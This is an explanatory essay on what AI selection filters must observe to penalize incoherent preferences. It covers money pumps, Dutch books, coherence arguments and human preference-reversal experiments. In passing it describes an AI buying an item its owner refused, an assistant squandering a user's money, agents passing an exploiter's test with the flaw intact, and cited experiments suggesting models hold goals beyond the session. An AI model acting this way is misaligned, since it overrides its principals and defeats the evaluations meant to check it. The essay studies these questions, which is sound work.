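# When Selection Penalizes Incoherent Preferences: What a Filter on AI Systems Must Observe

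## What a selection filter must observe to detect incoherent preferences

Developers build many versions of an AI system and keep few of them. Training adjusts a model to improve a score, evaluation helps a company decide which model to release, and markets keep the products that customers pay for. Each of these is a selection filter, a process that keeps, changes or discards AI systems according to a score. Most such scores measure performance on tasks, such as whether a program ran or an answer matched the key.

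An agent, meaning anything that chooses between options, can also go wrong in a way that no single task reveals. Suppose someone picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. None of these choices is a mistake on its own, but together they are incoherent, meaning that no single consistent ranking can produce them all. Where the options are gambles, preferences are incoherent if no single set of probabilities and utilities (numbers for how much the agent wants each outcome) can produce them. Choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, as in the drinks example, is called a preference cycle.

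Whether a filter weeds out incoherent preferences depends on what it observes. A wrong result on one task is a task failure, which can be judged against a standard outside the agent. A preference cycle is a relation between several choices by the same agent, so a filter that scores every choice but never compares them can miss it.

### Marking choices one at a time

Suppose a task standard ranks A first, then B, then C. Agent X chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, which is a cycle. Agent Y consistently ranks B first, then A, then C. Agent Z consistently ranks C first, then B, then A. A filter tests each agent on all three pairs and gives one mark for each choice that matches the standard.

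| Agent | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (cycle) | A | B | C | 2 |
| Y (ranks B, A, C) | B | B | A | 2 |
| Z (ranks C, B, A) | B | C | C | 0 |

In separate scoring, the filter scores each choice on its own and adds up the scores. X and Y get the same total, although only Y has a ranking. The incoherent X also scores well above the coherent Z, so a filter that keeps two of the three agents keeps X.

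Changing the marks would not fix this. Each agent has a mirror image that makes the opposite choice in every pair of options. Together, the two agents make every possible choice once, so under any set of marks, all mirror pairs have the same combined total. Here that total is 3, with 2 for X and 1 for its mirror image, which follows the cycle backwards. Other marks could push X below half the total, but the backward cycle would then rise above half. The six consistent rankings of three options form three mirror pairs, and in each mirror pair at least one ranking gets half or less, so the backward cycle would beat at least three consistent agents. Therefore, no set of separate marks puts both cycles below every consistent ranking.

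Scoring each choice separately can still remove cycles as a by-product. Only the set of choices that follows the ranking A, B, C scores 3 out of 3, and that set is coherent. A filter that keeps only perfect scorers would therefore discard X without comparing any two of its choices.

### Selection of coherence and selection for it

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, distinguished selection for a trait from selection of a trait. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) writes that there is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait when the individuals that have it do better on average, for whatever reason. The standard example, which Sober (2010) uses in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. There was selection for pumping, and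 the noise came with it as a by-product.

Sober also used a toy that is a literal filter. *From Toys to Games* describes it as four platforms with holes in them, the widest holes at the top and the narrowest at the base, and balls of different sizes and colours inside. If all the smallest balls happen to be green, only green balls reach the bottom, but they get through because they are small.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor denied that natural selection can separate two traits that always occur together. Sober replied that "selection for" is an ordinary causal claim, which an experimenter can test by intervening. The experimenter could stop the heart from pumping but leave the noise, then muffle the noise but leave the pumping, and see which change harms the animal. A filter for AI systems can be tested the same way, by holding an agent's marks fixed, varying its coherence, and seeing whether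 the outcome for the agent changes. X and Y allow this test because they have equal marks but only Y is coherent. The filter treats them alike, so separate scoring does not select for coherence. The strict filter that keeps only perfect scorers selects for agreement with the standard, with coherence as a by-product.

When coherence is only a by-product of selection for another trait, it extends only as far as that trait does. An agent with perfect marks on A, B and C can have a preference cycle over D, E and F if no standard covers them. The same caution applies to measurements of current systems. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that cycles were rarer in the more capable of 20 models, with a correlation of −0.67 on its Quora data. That result fits coherence being a by-product of capability as well as it fits a penalty on cycles.

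### Letting someone trade on the cycle

We now add an exploiter, a person or program that searches for trades on which an incoherent agent is sure to lose. Each agent starts with option C and 100 units of money, and will pay the exploiter's fee of 1 unit per swap to move to an option it prefers.

The exploiter offers X B for C, then A for B, then C for A. X prefers what it is offered each time and pays one unit for each swap, so after three swaps it holds C again and has 97 units left. After 30 swaps, it holds C and has 70 units. Y pays one unit to move from C to B, refuses all later offers, and has 99 units left. Z already holds its favourite and keeps all 100 units.

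X is a victim of a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with its original holding and less money. In an example from *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), a university dean offers a candidate three contracts, in which a higher rank always comes with a lower salary. The candidate pays $20 for each of three swaps and ends up with the first contract, $60 poorer. The idea dates from a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes.

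The version for probabilities is the Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable at the agent's stated probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a small example. Someone believes a claim to degree 0.51 and its negation to degree 0.51, and so will pay 51 cents for a bet on each that pays $1 if it wins. The two bets cost $1.02 together and exactly one of them wins, so the bettor loses 2 cents either way. Neither bet looks bad by itself, but the two probabilities add up to more than 1, and only someone who sells both bets can profit from that.

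X and Y have the same pair marks, but their totals in the exploiter's ledger differ by 29 units. The ledger also ranks Z first, even though Z got every question wrong. This is because it measures what an agent loses by acting on its own preferences, not whether those preferences suit the task. A developer who cares about both needs the ledger and the pair marks.

### The conditions

The example yields four conditions under which a filter penalizes incoherent preferences themselves:

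1. The filter records linked choices by one agent, that is, choices that share options and so can contradict one another.
2. It fixes what counts as the same option.
3. It scores the choices jointly, or lets an exploiter turn the contradiction into a loss.
4. The score feeds back: it changes the agent or decides whether the agent stays.

To detect that X's preferences are incoherent, a filter must observe all three of its choices: A over B, B over C, and C over A. If the filter tests only A against B and B against C, X answers exactly as an agent with the ranking A, B, C would, and gets full marks. The other two combinations also fit consistent rankings: B over C and C over A fit B, C, A, while C over A and A over B fit C, A, B. Any score computed from only two of the answers will therefore be the same for X as for some consistent agent. With more options, the filter will usually miss at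 least one pair in a triple. A hundred options make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and a filter that draws 200 pairs at random will, on average, observe all three pairs in about ten triples.

The answers must also come from one agent. Suppose three agents rank the options, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If a filter records A over B from the first, B over C from the second, and C over A from the third, the pooled answers form a cycle even though each agent is coherent. An agent that changes its mind between questions can produce the same false alarm, so *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) assumes that the agent's preferences don't change while it trades.

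Repeated trades can distinguish X from Y only if X starts each trade with what the previous one left it. Suppose X instead starts every morning with C and 100 units, and the exploiter offers it B for C. X pays 1 unit for B each time, but so would Y, so even a thousand mornings would not distinguish them. If X keeps B, the exploiter can then offer it A for B.

A common account of an agent's holdings can also reveal incoherent preferences. *A Deluxe Money Pump* (Dougherty, 2014) describes a customer with cyclic tastes who already owns a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. The seller offers strawberry for vanilla plus some money, chocolate for strawberry, and vanilla for chocolate. The customer does not need the proceeds of one trade to make the next. After all three trades, the customer has the same three pints and less money, but only someone who looks at the whole freezer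 can see this.

Perhaps X wanted "C after A" at the end of the round, which is a different option from the C it began with, so its choices contain no cycle. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) gives the example of a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 more to reach Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. If the options are cities, the traveller has paid $150 to go in a circle, but if they are whole histories, the choices fit a preference for the round trip. Nobody returns to exactly the same state anyway, since the traveller is now older and has new memories. A later note on the essay withdraws confidence in its two formal definitions of coherence, but this difficulty doesn't depend on them. Critics extend the argument to conclude that any behaviour fits some utility function. To avoid this problem, a filter needs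 a rule, set in advance, that C counts as the same option however the system reached it.

A filter can also flag reasonable preferences as cyclic if it describes outcomes too coarsely. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes someone who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying home from the mountains would be cowardly. A filter that records "home" as one option detects a cycle, but the cycle disappears if "home" and "home, as a coward" are separate options. Gustafsson's rule is to treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. That seems right as philosophy, but it leaves the filter's designer to judge which differences an agent may sensibly care about. This judgment is easy for labelled tokens but will often be contestable for job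 offers or drafts of an essay.

Joint scoring gives a mark that depends on how several linked choices fit together. A simple version subtracts 3 marks whenever the three answers form a cycle. X drops from 2 to −1, below Z, while Y keeps its 2. This rule requires no trading and also penalizes the backward cycle. An exploiter achieves a similar result, but it must hold goods the agent wants, find the cycle, and get the agent to act on it.

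**Feedback.** If the exploiter keeps its 30 units and nobody checks the ledger, X carries on as before. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an entity could reform itself only if it could detect the inconsistency, faced a realistic loss large enough to matter, took the loss as a reason to change, and had the power to alter its own preferences. X might not meet the third requirement, since it could equally conclude that ending up poorer is fine because it approved of every trade.

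A developer can detect and alter an agent's incoherent preferences, but may have little interest in coherence itself. An outside party with power over an agent mostly wants the agent's preferences to match its own, and AI Impacts finds it unclear whether coherence adds a further motive. In the example, a developer who has the task standard would correct X's answer on A against C. That correction brings X to 3 out of 3 and breaks the cycle, even if the developer never noticed the cycle.

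The penalty also has to be large enough to change which agent the filter keeps. If the filter keeps whichever agent has more money in total, it will keep X over Y as long as X's other work earns over 29 units more than Y's.

### Passing the exploiter's test with the cycle intact

X can protect its money without changing its preferences. The crudest way is to refuse unfamiliar trades. X then finishes with C and 100 units, exactly like Z, but if asked afterwards to choose between A and B, B and C, and C and A, it gives the same answers as before. Dougherty quotes a more thoughtful version of this point from the philosopher Frederic Schick, who says that an agent that sees what trades are coming may reject the offer and stop the pump.

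An agent that still trades can also avoid exploitation by looking ahead. It uses backward induction, predicting its own later choices and working back to the present one. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz go through the steps for a cyclic agent, which apply directly to X. Suppose X knows that exactly three offers are coming (B for C, A for B, C for A), and that refusing one ends the trading.

- At the last offer X would hold A, and would pay to get C.
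- At the middle offer X would hold B. Accepting would therefore leave it with C in the end, and it prefers B to C, so it would refuse.
- At the opening offer, accepting therefore means ending with B, and refusing means keeping C. X accepts.

X trades once and stops with B and 99 units, which is also Y's result. If X knows that thirty offers are coming, the same reasoning leads it to refuse the first and finish with C and 100 units, which is also Z's result. In both cases the ledger looks like a coherent agent's, even though X's cyclic preferences determined every step of its calculation.

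Dougherty points out that refusal protects an agent only if it secures what the agent already has. Wlodek Rabinowicz designed a pump that removes this security by repeating any refused offer. If X faces three rounds of this pump, backward induction now leads it to accept every time, because it expects to trade in the later rounds whatever it does in the present one. It ends with C and 97.

Critics objected that the reasoning requires X to keep trusting itself to choose rationally even after it has made an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's "Upfront" pump avoids this objection. The exploiter first offers to let X pay 1 unit to keep C and end the trading. If X declines, it may swap C for A, and if it declines that too, it may swap C for B. X would take B at the last step, so at the middle step it would take A, which it prefers to B. At the first step, X is therefore choosing between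 A and C minus 1 unit. It prefers the latter, so it pays to keep something it already owned. Each recommended move ends the trading, so X never has to predict what it would do after a mistake.

So a better exploiter catches a cyclic agent that looks ahead, but only if the agent deliberates in certain ways. In *Money pump with foresight*, Rabinowicz (2000) says that a resolute chooser, which makes a plan and sticks to it, escapes exploitation altogether. For agents that leave some pairs of options unranked, *There are no coherence theorems* proposes a related policy of never taking an option worse than one already turned down. A filter could also give the exploiter information that the agent lacks, but it would then catch coherent agents that were exploited only because they knew less, as well as more of the cyclic ones.

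If a developer trains X on the exploiter's ledger, X can raise its score by acquiring a consistent ranking or by learning to refuse trades, and learning to refuse may well be the smaller change. The filter therefore selects for being hard to exploit, and it selects for coherence only to the extent that the agent becomes hard to exploit by becoming coherent. *On Money Pumps* (2001) formally defines invulnerability to money pumps and proves that behaviour can meet this definition while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions.

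## The argument that pressure for competence is enough

A long-running argument in AI safety implies that developers need no special test for incoherent preferences, because the ordinary pressure to build capable systems will remove them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) asked listeners to imagine preferring Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Anyone who acted on those preferences would drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards. Competitors can exploit such weaknesses, so markets and natural selection push agents towards consistency, but only while a competitor is exploiting the weakness. Omohundro expected an AI that could redesign itself to go further, looking for every weakness it might have and removing those that didn't take too many resources to remove.

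In Omohundro's view, this process ends with an expected-utility maximizer. For each possible act, such an agent multiplies the utility of every outcome by its probability and adds the results, then picks the act with the highest total, or at least chooses as if it had done so. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the paper behind the talk, calls tendencies of this kind "drives" because they will appear in advanced AI of any design unless someone counteracts them.

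Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the argument. The philosopher Adam Bales reconstructed it from two main premises in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). The first is that an exploiter can inflict a sure loss on any agent that doesn't choose like an expected-utility maximizer. The second is that highly capable AI systems won't be exploitable, because developers will have worked hard to make them competent, and being exploitable would make them less competent.

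### From cycles to expected utility

An agent will act as an expected-utility maximizer if its preferences meet four conditions. Completeness requires it to be able to compare any two options, and transitivity rules out cycles. Independence requires its preference between two gambles to stay the same when both carry the same added chance of a third outcome. Continuity requires it to give up a sure outcome for a better one that carries a small enough risk of a worse one.

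Many people violate independence. Most prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair offered only if the player wins a coin toss. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) shows how these preferences can lose the player money, using a switch that selects either the million (A) or the gamble (B) and starts at A. Before the toss, the player pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the player wins the toss, A now guarantees the million, so the player pays another penny to move the switch back, and ends up two pennies poorer than if they had left it alone.

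A filter can detect this contradiction only if it records the player's choices both before and after the toss. If the player loses the toss, there is no later choice, and the record shows only a penny spent on a losing gamble.

Continuity is harder to defend with a money pump. Suppose an agent ranks A above B and B above C, but won't give up B for a chance of A if there is any risk of C. An exploiter can charge this agent a penny to remove a risk of C, however small. That isn't a sure loss, though it may look like a bad bargain, and Bales knows of no argument that produces a sure loss. Bales suggests that one repair is to assume continuity to keep the model simple. Even then, defenders of the argument have to show that development would remove the incoherence that money pumps do exploit.

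### What the fruit trades require

*Agency and Coherence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an example that Yudkowsky gave in a 2021 dialogue. An agent trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples, so it has lost an apple and gained nothing. Yudkowsky claims that as training removes losses like this, the agent's separate habits come to fit together and its behaviour approximates expected-utility maximization, even though nothing inside the agent checks the whole for consistency.

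For this to work, the score has to reflect the missing apple. If a grader marks each trade separately, all three may look fair. If the training episode ends on Monday night and Tuesday begins with a fresh basket of fruit, no basket will be missing an apple. The training process has to follow one stock of fruit through all three trades, count the apples at the end, and favour agents that still have five apples over the one that has four.

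Even that count doesn't single out incoherence, because a trader with consistent preferences could also finish with four apples if they wrongly expected the price of oranges to rise.

Some tasks do supply the comparison that the argument needs. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a hospital administrator has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If the administrator buys the transplant and turns down the machine, swapping them would save two more lives and leave $900,000 to spend. Apart from complications with very large purchases, a set of choices that fits no single price per life can always be improved in this way. A hospital that counts the lives saved by the whole budget therefore penalizes inconsistent prices, even if nobody there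 knows what coherence is. If it checked only whether each purchase saves lives, it would approve the transplant without detecting the inconsistency.

Yudkowsky's general statement of the argument allows for such gaps. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* claims that strong and general optimization will remove wasteful behaviour when a better alternative is easy to compute. It also concedes that some kind of pressure might produce a very capable agent and still be sure to leave a particular form of incoherence in place. Incoherence that never harms the agent could survive as well. A companion article, *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, gives two reasons to expect strong and general pressure: the practical ways of building powerful agents tend to involve it, and such agents would probably apply it to themselves. Yudkowsky put the probability of such pressure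 at 75%. But however strong the pressure is, it is not general in the sense the argument needs if it never compares some of an agent's choices.

### Shah's objection and Grace's reply

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different problem in 2018. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes it as follows. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximizing a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. For example, a robot that lies twitching on the floor maximizes the function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. Bales agrees, and concludes that the argument predicts nothing about AI systems until someone specifies which utility functions they are likely to have.

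A defender of the original argument later replied that reinforcement learning usually trains a system by rewarding later outcomes, so strategies that run in circles score worse. On this view, a preference for the circular journey itself wouldn't survive training. Another participant called this argument valid but pointed out that it adds the premise that the agent cares about outcomes. By grading the final state, the trainer in effect treats C as the same option however the agent reached it.

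Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, answered Shah by looking at conflicts inside the agent. Two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one happy to stay and the other stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars stay parked for now, but the second couple is more likely to drive off once they settle the argument. Similarly, an observer can always invent a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour, but the agent may still have conflicting preferences that give it a reason to change. Grace adds that coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, since it can make some behaviours more likely than others.

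Grace's more realistic case is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for evenings only, but the original $5 membership had no such restriction. The assistant's choices are coherent if it enjoys talking to the gym's sales bot. But if it wants the user to have a good membership and also to keep their money, and weighs these goals differently from one offer to the next, it is giving away the user's money by its own standards.

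A filter that observes only the bill can't distinguish these two assistants. One critic of Grace's essay complained that it never defines internal preferences, and that its closest attempt describes behaviour, with a preference tending to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. If that is right, distinguishing the assistants requires observing more linked choices, such as what each does when the same memberships come up in a different order, or when there is no sales bot to talk to.

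Shah and Grace disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Shah accepted that coherence arguments can explain how a system with weak or conflicting goals comes to pursue goals more strongly. Shah had meant to attack an earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals at all.

### What each of Grace's three routes observes

Grace names three ways the costs of incoherence could lead to change. The agent could reform itself, its makers could select more coherent versions, or coherent agents could outcompete it. Grace works through only self-reform and expects the others to be similar, but the three differ a good deal in what they observe.

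An agent that inspects itself could observe the most, because it can compare preferences it has never acted on. It still has to decide which preference to give up. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it designs a successor that prefers A to C. Bales points out that the successor will pay to swap C for A, which the original agent regards as paying to be worse off. Any other repair also overrides one of the agent's present preferences. Bales also finds it unclear whether to expect AI systems to modify themselves this way.

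Makers mostly measure whether a system does what they want. In one of Grace's examples, the owner of an AI refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and the AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The owner has a reason to correct the AI as soon as the receipt arrives. But an AI that consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays is coherent and disagrees with its owner only about what they are worth. The owner can see the disagreement from the receipt but can't tell whether the AI is coherent. The AI could also have a preference cycle over things the owner never asks it to buy.

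Competition depends on even less information, only how well an agent does overall and any trades that rivals happen to offer. Grace describes a company that rotates through three chief executives, expanding into textiles one week and cutting everything outside its main business the next. It wastes money even if no rival tries to exploit it. But competition acts on the company's overall results, so a good enough product could pay for the waste indefinitely. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong any of these forces are, and notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

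### Traps met by chance and traps set on purpose

Competitive pressure against incoherence depends partly on whether other agents look for contradictions to exploit. *Agency and Coherence* describes a hypothetical population of replicators, each with random reflexes that turn one situation into another. Some turn A into B, B into C, and C back into A, so they make no progress. Others never undo their own work, so they reach useful situations more often and leave more copies. At this stage, an incoherent replicator loses out only when it meets a situation that triggers its contradictory reflexes. Once coherent agents are common, they can seek out incoherent ones and take their resources, which increases the pressure.

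The post applies the same contrast to machine learning. Developers generally train a model alone, on data or in an environment not designed to expose its inconsistencies, so it encounters traps at random. A model trained among agents that search for its inconsistencies would face more pressure. The post also says that even the weaker pressure would accumulate with enough training. That can be true only for traps that appear in the training data and affect the model's score. More training of the same kind won't remove a contradiction that never lowers the score.

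A comment under the post shows how an incoherent agent can win even when incoherence hurts its performance. It compares a coherent agent that takes 1 unit of time per step with an agent that takes 0.99 units but makes an incoherent move on 1% of its steps. The faster agent wins on average in searches up to 68 steps deep. That figure follows if a single incoherent step loses the race, because the chance of avoiding one is about 50.5% over 68 steps (0.99⁶⁸) and just below 50% over 69.

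The result depends heavily on how much a mistake sets an agent back. If an incoherent step only wastes the time it takes, the agent with faster but sometimes incoherent steps needs 0.99 ÷ 0.99 = 1 unit of time per useful step on average, and the two agents tie at any depth. If the step also undoes an earlier one, the coherent agent progresses about 1% faster. The commenter accepts that an exploiter would change the calculation, but notes that a coherent agent able to exploit others has to evolve first.

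### What exploitation takes, and what coherence costs

Even in a world full of capable agents, a contradiction in an AI's preferences may go unexploited. Bales argues that other agents would have to know about the preferences, want to exploit them, and be able to. If the AI has cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, for instance, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them. Ordinary events could also lead the AI through a losing sequence of choices without an exploiter, but that creates pressure only against contradictions that such events expose. Access to an AI's source code might make its weaknesses easier to find, and Bales leaves open how much that would change.

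Coherence also offers little protection against most real exploitation. Fraudsters use false information, employers use economic power, states use threats, and skilled investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with. These methods all work on agents with perfectly consistent preferences, so an exploiter who finds no cycle in an agent's preferences can use one of them instead. A developer worried about such losses might do better to teach the system about finance than to make its preferences coherent.

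Bales lists that as one of the disadvantages of coherence, and the computation it requires as another. An agent that distinguishes many possible states of the world can't feasibly calculate the expected utility of everything it might do. It can approximate, or it can describe the world more coarsely and lose detail that may matter. Greater intelligence may even make consistency harder, because an agent that notices more differences can have preferences about more things, and those preferences can conflict in more ways.

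Bales also points to successful institutions that can have cyclic preferences. A majority vote can produce a cycle even when each voter's preferences are coherent, as can pooling the answers of coherent agents. If three members of a company board rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, two favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote. A democracy's preferences can also cycle over time, because each new government may rank the options differently from the last.

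Bales presents these cases as suggestive rather than decisive, which seems right. They show that a cycle is possible, but not how often boards' votes produce one, and a board that rarely votes in cycles loses little by it. Still, competition evidently doesn't force companies to adopt a voting rule that would exclude cycles.

Bales therefore accepts that development will push AI systems towards behaving more like agents that are immune to exploitation, but rejects the stronger claim that capable systems will be immune. The push will be stronger in situations the systems are likely to encounter, and stronger still where exploitation is a serious risk. This leaves largely open how close they will get to immunity. The result also depends on where a system operates, so an AI that trades all day might have consistent preferences about prices and incoherent ones about everything else.

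### Does coherence belong to minds or to tasks?

In 2025, contributors to LessWrong disagreed about what the pressure for competence makes coherent. One doubted that training for capability would produce coherent minds, starting from an analogy with people. People earn money, befriend powerful people or take courses to get more done, but they go on long reflective walks or try very different things to sort out their own desires. The contributor argued that becoming capable mostly requires knowledge of the world, while becoming coherent requires knowing and changing oneself, and that a mind with limited computing power has to trade one against the other.

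Another contributor replied that tasks require coherence, whatever minds are like. A long project across several fields will fail if whatever carries it out keeps changing its aim. AI companies already push for this consistency when they compete to have their models finish longer tasks. The same contributor expected minds to become coherent too, as the parts with long-term goals brought the others under control or bargained with each other. The doubter largely accepted the point about tasks but rejected the one about minds, arguing that data and environment shape a mind more than its current goals do, and that training might not reward long-term goals at all.

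They also disagreed about current models. The doubter thought that models mostly try to carry out each instruction they receive, since they don't scheme to obtain more tasks. Someone else cited experiments on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in which instruction-following could not fully explain the models' behaviour unless they also had preferences that reach beyond the current session.

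The difference matters for a filter because a task score usually covers one task. Suppose three departments of a company, in separate sessions, each ask the same AI model to decide whether to change the company's supplier. The model switches from C to B for the first department, from B to A for the second, and from A to C for the third, paying a fee each time. Each department may rate the work a success, although the company has paid three fees and is back with its original supplier.

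## Laboratory experiments that exploited people's inconsistent choices

An exploiter's effect on inconsistent preferences is easiest to study in people, because an experimenter can act as the exploiter and charge real money. Most such experiments use a pattern called preference reversal. Given a choice between a likely bet (an 81% chance of £4) and a long shot (a 19% chance of £18), many people choose the likely bet but put a higher price on the long shot.

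*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) first demonstrated the pattern. When real payoffs were at stake, participants made the classic reversal, choosing the likely bet but pricing the long shot higher, in 32% of cases, according to Braga's (2003) review, *Preference Reversal*. They made the opposite reversal in only 5%. Carelessness alone should produce more equal numbers. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards for the odds. If they adjust too little, they can overprice a bet with an £18 prize by much more than one with a £4 prize.

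The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this finding in 1979. They also used real money, and still found classic reversals in 26% of cases and opposite ones in 8%.

Suppose someone chooses the likely bet but prices it at $3 and the long shot at $5. Taken literally, these answers form a preference cycle, in which the person prefers the long shot to $4, $4 to the likely bet, and the likely bet to the long shot. But when Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman (1990) offered people such choices directly, only 10% of the reversals they could diagnose were cycles. In about two thirds, people preferred the cash to either bet, even though they had priced the long shot above that sum. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, also concluded that cyclic choices are not the main cause. Most of the contradiction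 is between choosing and pricing. Prices alone always produce a ranking, so a filter has to record both choices and prices from the same person.

### Charging people for a reversal

An experimenter can exploit a reversal with three trades. Using the prices above, the experimenter sells the participant the long shot for $5, swaps it for the likely bet, and buys the likely bet back for $3. The participant again has no bet and is $2 poorer. This works only if participants are willing to both buy and sell at the prices they gave.

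Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien ran this money pump in 1985. Participants chose between the bets in six pairs and priced every bet. They lost money on each reversal, then repeated all the tasks. The average number of reversals per person fell from 2.42 to 1.60, compared with a fall from 1.89 to 1.68 in a group that was not exploited. Braga reads this as a clear effect of exploitation. But the exploited group began with more reversals and both groups ended with similar averages, so some of its larger fall may be a return to normal after an unusually inconsistent first run.

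Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) ran a simpler experiment that gives stronger evidence. Their 83 participants considered one pair of bets at a time, stating which bet they preferred and a "fair" price for each. Anyone who set a higher price on the bet they hadn't preferred went through the losing trades, then answered again about the same pair until their answers were consistent. On the first pair, 29 people gave inconsistent answers, and they stopped after an average of 1.7 rounds of losses.

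The lesson carried over to new bets. Only 5 of those 29 people reversed on the second pair, and none did on the third. Some of this improvement might have come from practice, but on the third pair, 6 of the 43 people who had not yet lost money reversed, compared with 1 of the 40 who had. Everyone in the second group had already shown that they were prone to reversals, so the comparison probably understates the effect of losing money.

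Chu and Chu's participants had to accept any trade that fitted their answers, so they could stop losing only by giving different answers.

Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that the lesson carried over to tasks in which nobody could exploit a reversal, even when the new choices were hypothetical and the prizes were experiences of nature. One such prize was seeing a grizzly bear, according to Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*. They also describe a follow-up by Todd Cherry and Jason Shogren (2007), which found similar effects when participants learned about money pumps from hypothetical examples and never lost any money.

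### New valuations or a new rule

Consistent answers don't prove that anyone's valuations changed. Braga points out that Chu and Chu's participants had no chance of playing the bets, so what they thought of the bets didn't affect their earnings. They could avoid every loss by giving the higher price to whichever bet they chose, even if they chose at random.

The hypothetical tasks don't show whether people had only learned to make their choices and prices match, because each task still included a choice and two prices. Cherry and colleagues' finding that people became consistent by lowering their prices, mainly for the long shot, is more informative. People could have matched the two just as well by changing their choices or raising the price of the likely bet. If overpriced long shots cause most reversals, as the direct choices suggest, lowering those prices is the right correction.

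In their follow-up, Cherry and Shogren found that exposure to money pumps also tended to lower the prices people put on unlikely prizes in tasks that didn't involve reversals. The matching rule can't explain this. Participants may have revalued long shots or adopted a blunter rule, such as always pricing long shots low. A money pump can't distinguish these explanations, because it can't exploit someone who chooses the likely bet and prices the long shot far too low.

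A better test would offer people a choice between the long shot and various sums of money. If each person's new price reflected what they wanted, they would take sums just above it and choose the long shot over sums just below it.

### Repeated auctions without an exploiter

Loomes and colleagues doubted that these experiments reveal much about ordinary markets. They argue that obvious money pumps outside the laboratory are mostly confidence tricks, and that people probably protect themselves more by ignoring unsolicited offers than by having consistent preferences. So they tested whether repeated trading removes preference reversals when nobody is looking for contradictions to exploit.

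Their 175 student participants traded the two bets described at the start of this section, in 33 groups of five or seven. In buying auctions, each person had £9 and stated the most they would pay for a bet. In selling auctions, each person owned the bet and stated the least they would accept for it. The group's median answer set the price, and everyone learned the price and whether they had traded. Each auction ran six times in a row. At the end of the session, participants chose between the two bets. The experimenters then picked one decision at random to carry out for real, so nobody saw how a bet turned out while the auctions were running.

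| Prices used | Classic reversals | Opposite reversals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling, round 1 | 49 | 10 | 59 |
| Selling, round 6 | 42 | 19 | 61 |
| Buying, round 1 | 39 | 10 | 49 |
| Buying, round 6 | 41 | 12 | 53 |

Repetition barely changed the buying results. In the selling auctions, the average asking price for the long shot fell from £5.39 to £4.14, which made classic reversals less common and opposite ones more common. But slightly more people were inconsistent at the end than at the beginning.

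The same auctions did reduce another inconsistency. People usually demand more to give up a bet than they would pay to get it. This gap shrank from an average of £1.46 to 53p for the long shot, and from 60p to 40p for the likely bet. Among the traders whose answers set the price, the gaps fell to 20p and 15p, which were not statistically distinguishable from zero. So participants were learning something from the auctions, but what they learned didn't make their prices agree with their choices.

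### Which bidding errors cost money

Loomes and colleagues explain what bidders can learn from an auction by working out when a mistaken bid costs them money. In a group of five buyers, the two highest bidders buy the bet and pay the third-highest bid. If one of them bid £4 for a long shot worth £3 to them, they overpay only if the third-highest bid is above £3.

- If the price is £3.50, they buy the bet for 50p more than it is worth to them, which gives them a reason to bid less next time.
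- If the price is £4.50, they don't buy it, and they wouldn't have bought it with an honest bid of £3 either.
- If the price is £2.50, they buy it and gain 50p, just as they would have with an honest bid.

Bidding too little works the same way. If this person bids £2, they miss a bargain only if the price is between £2 and £3. In general, a mistaken bid hurts the bidder only when the price falls between the bid and the true value.

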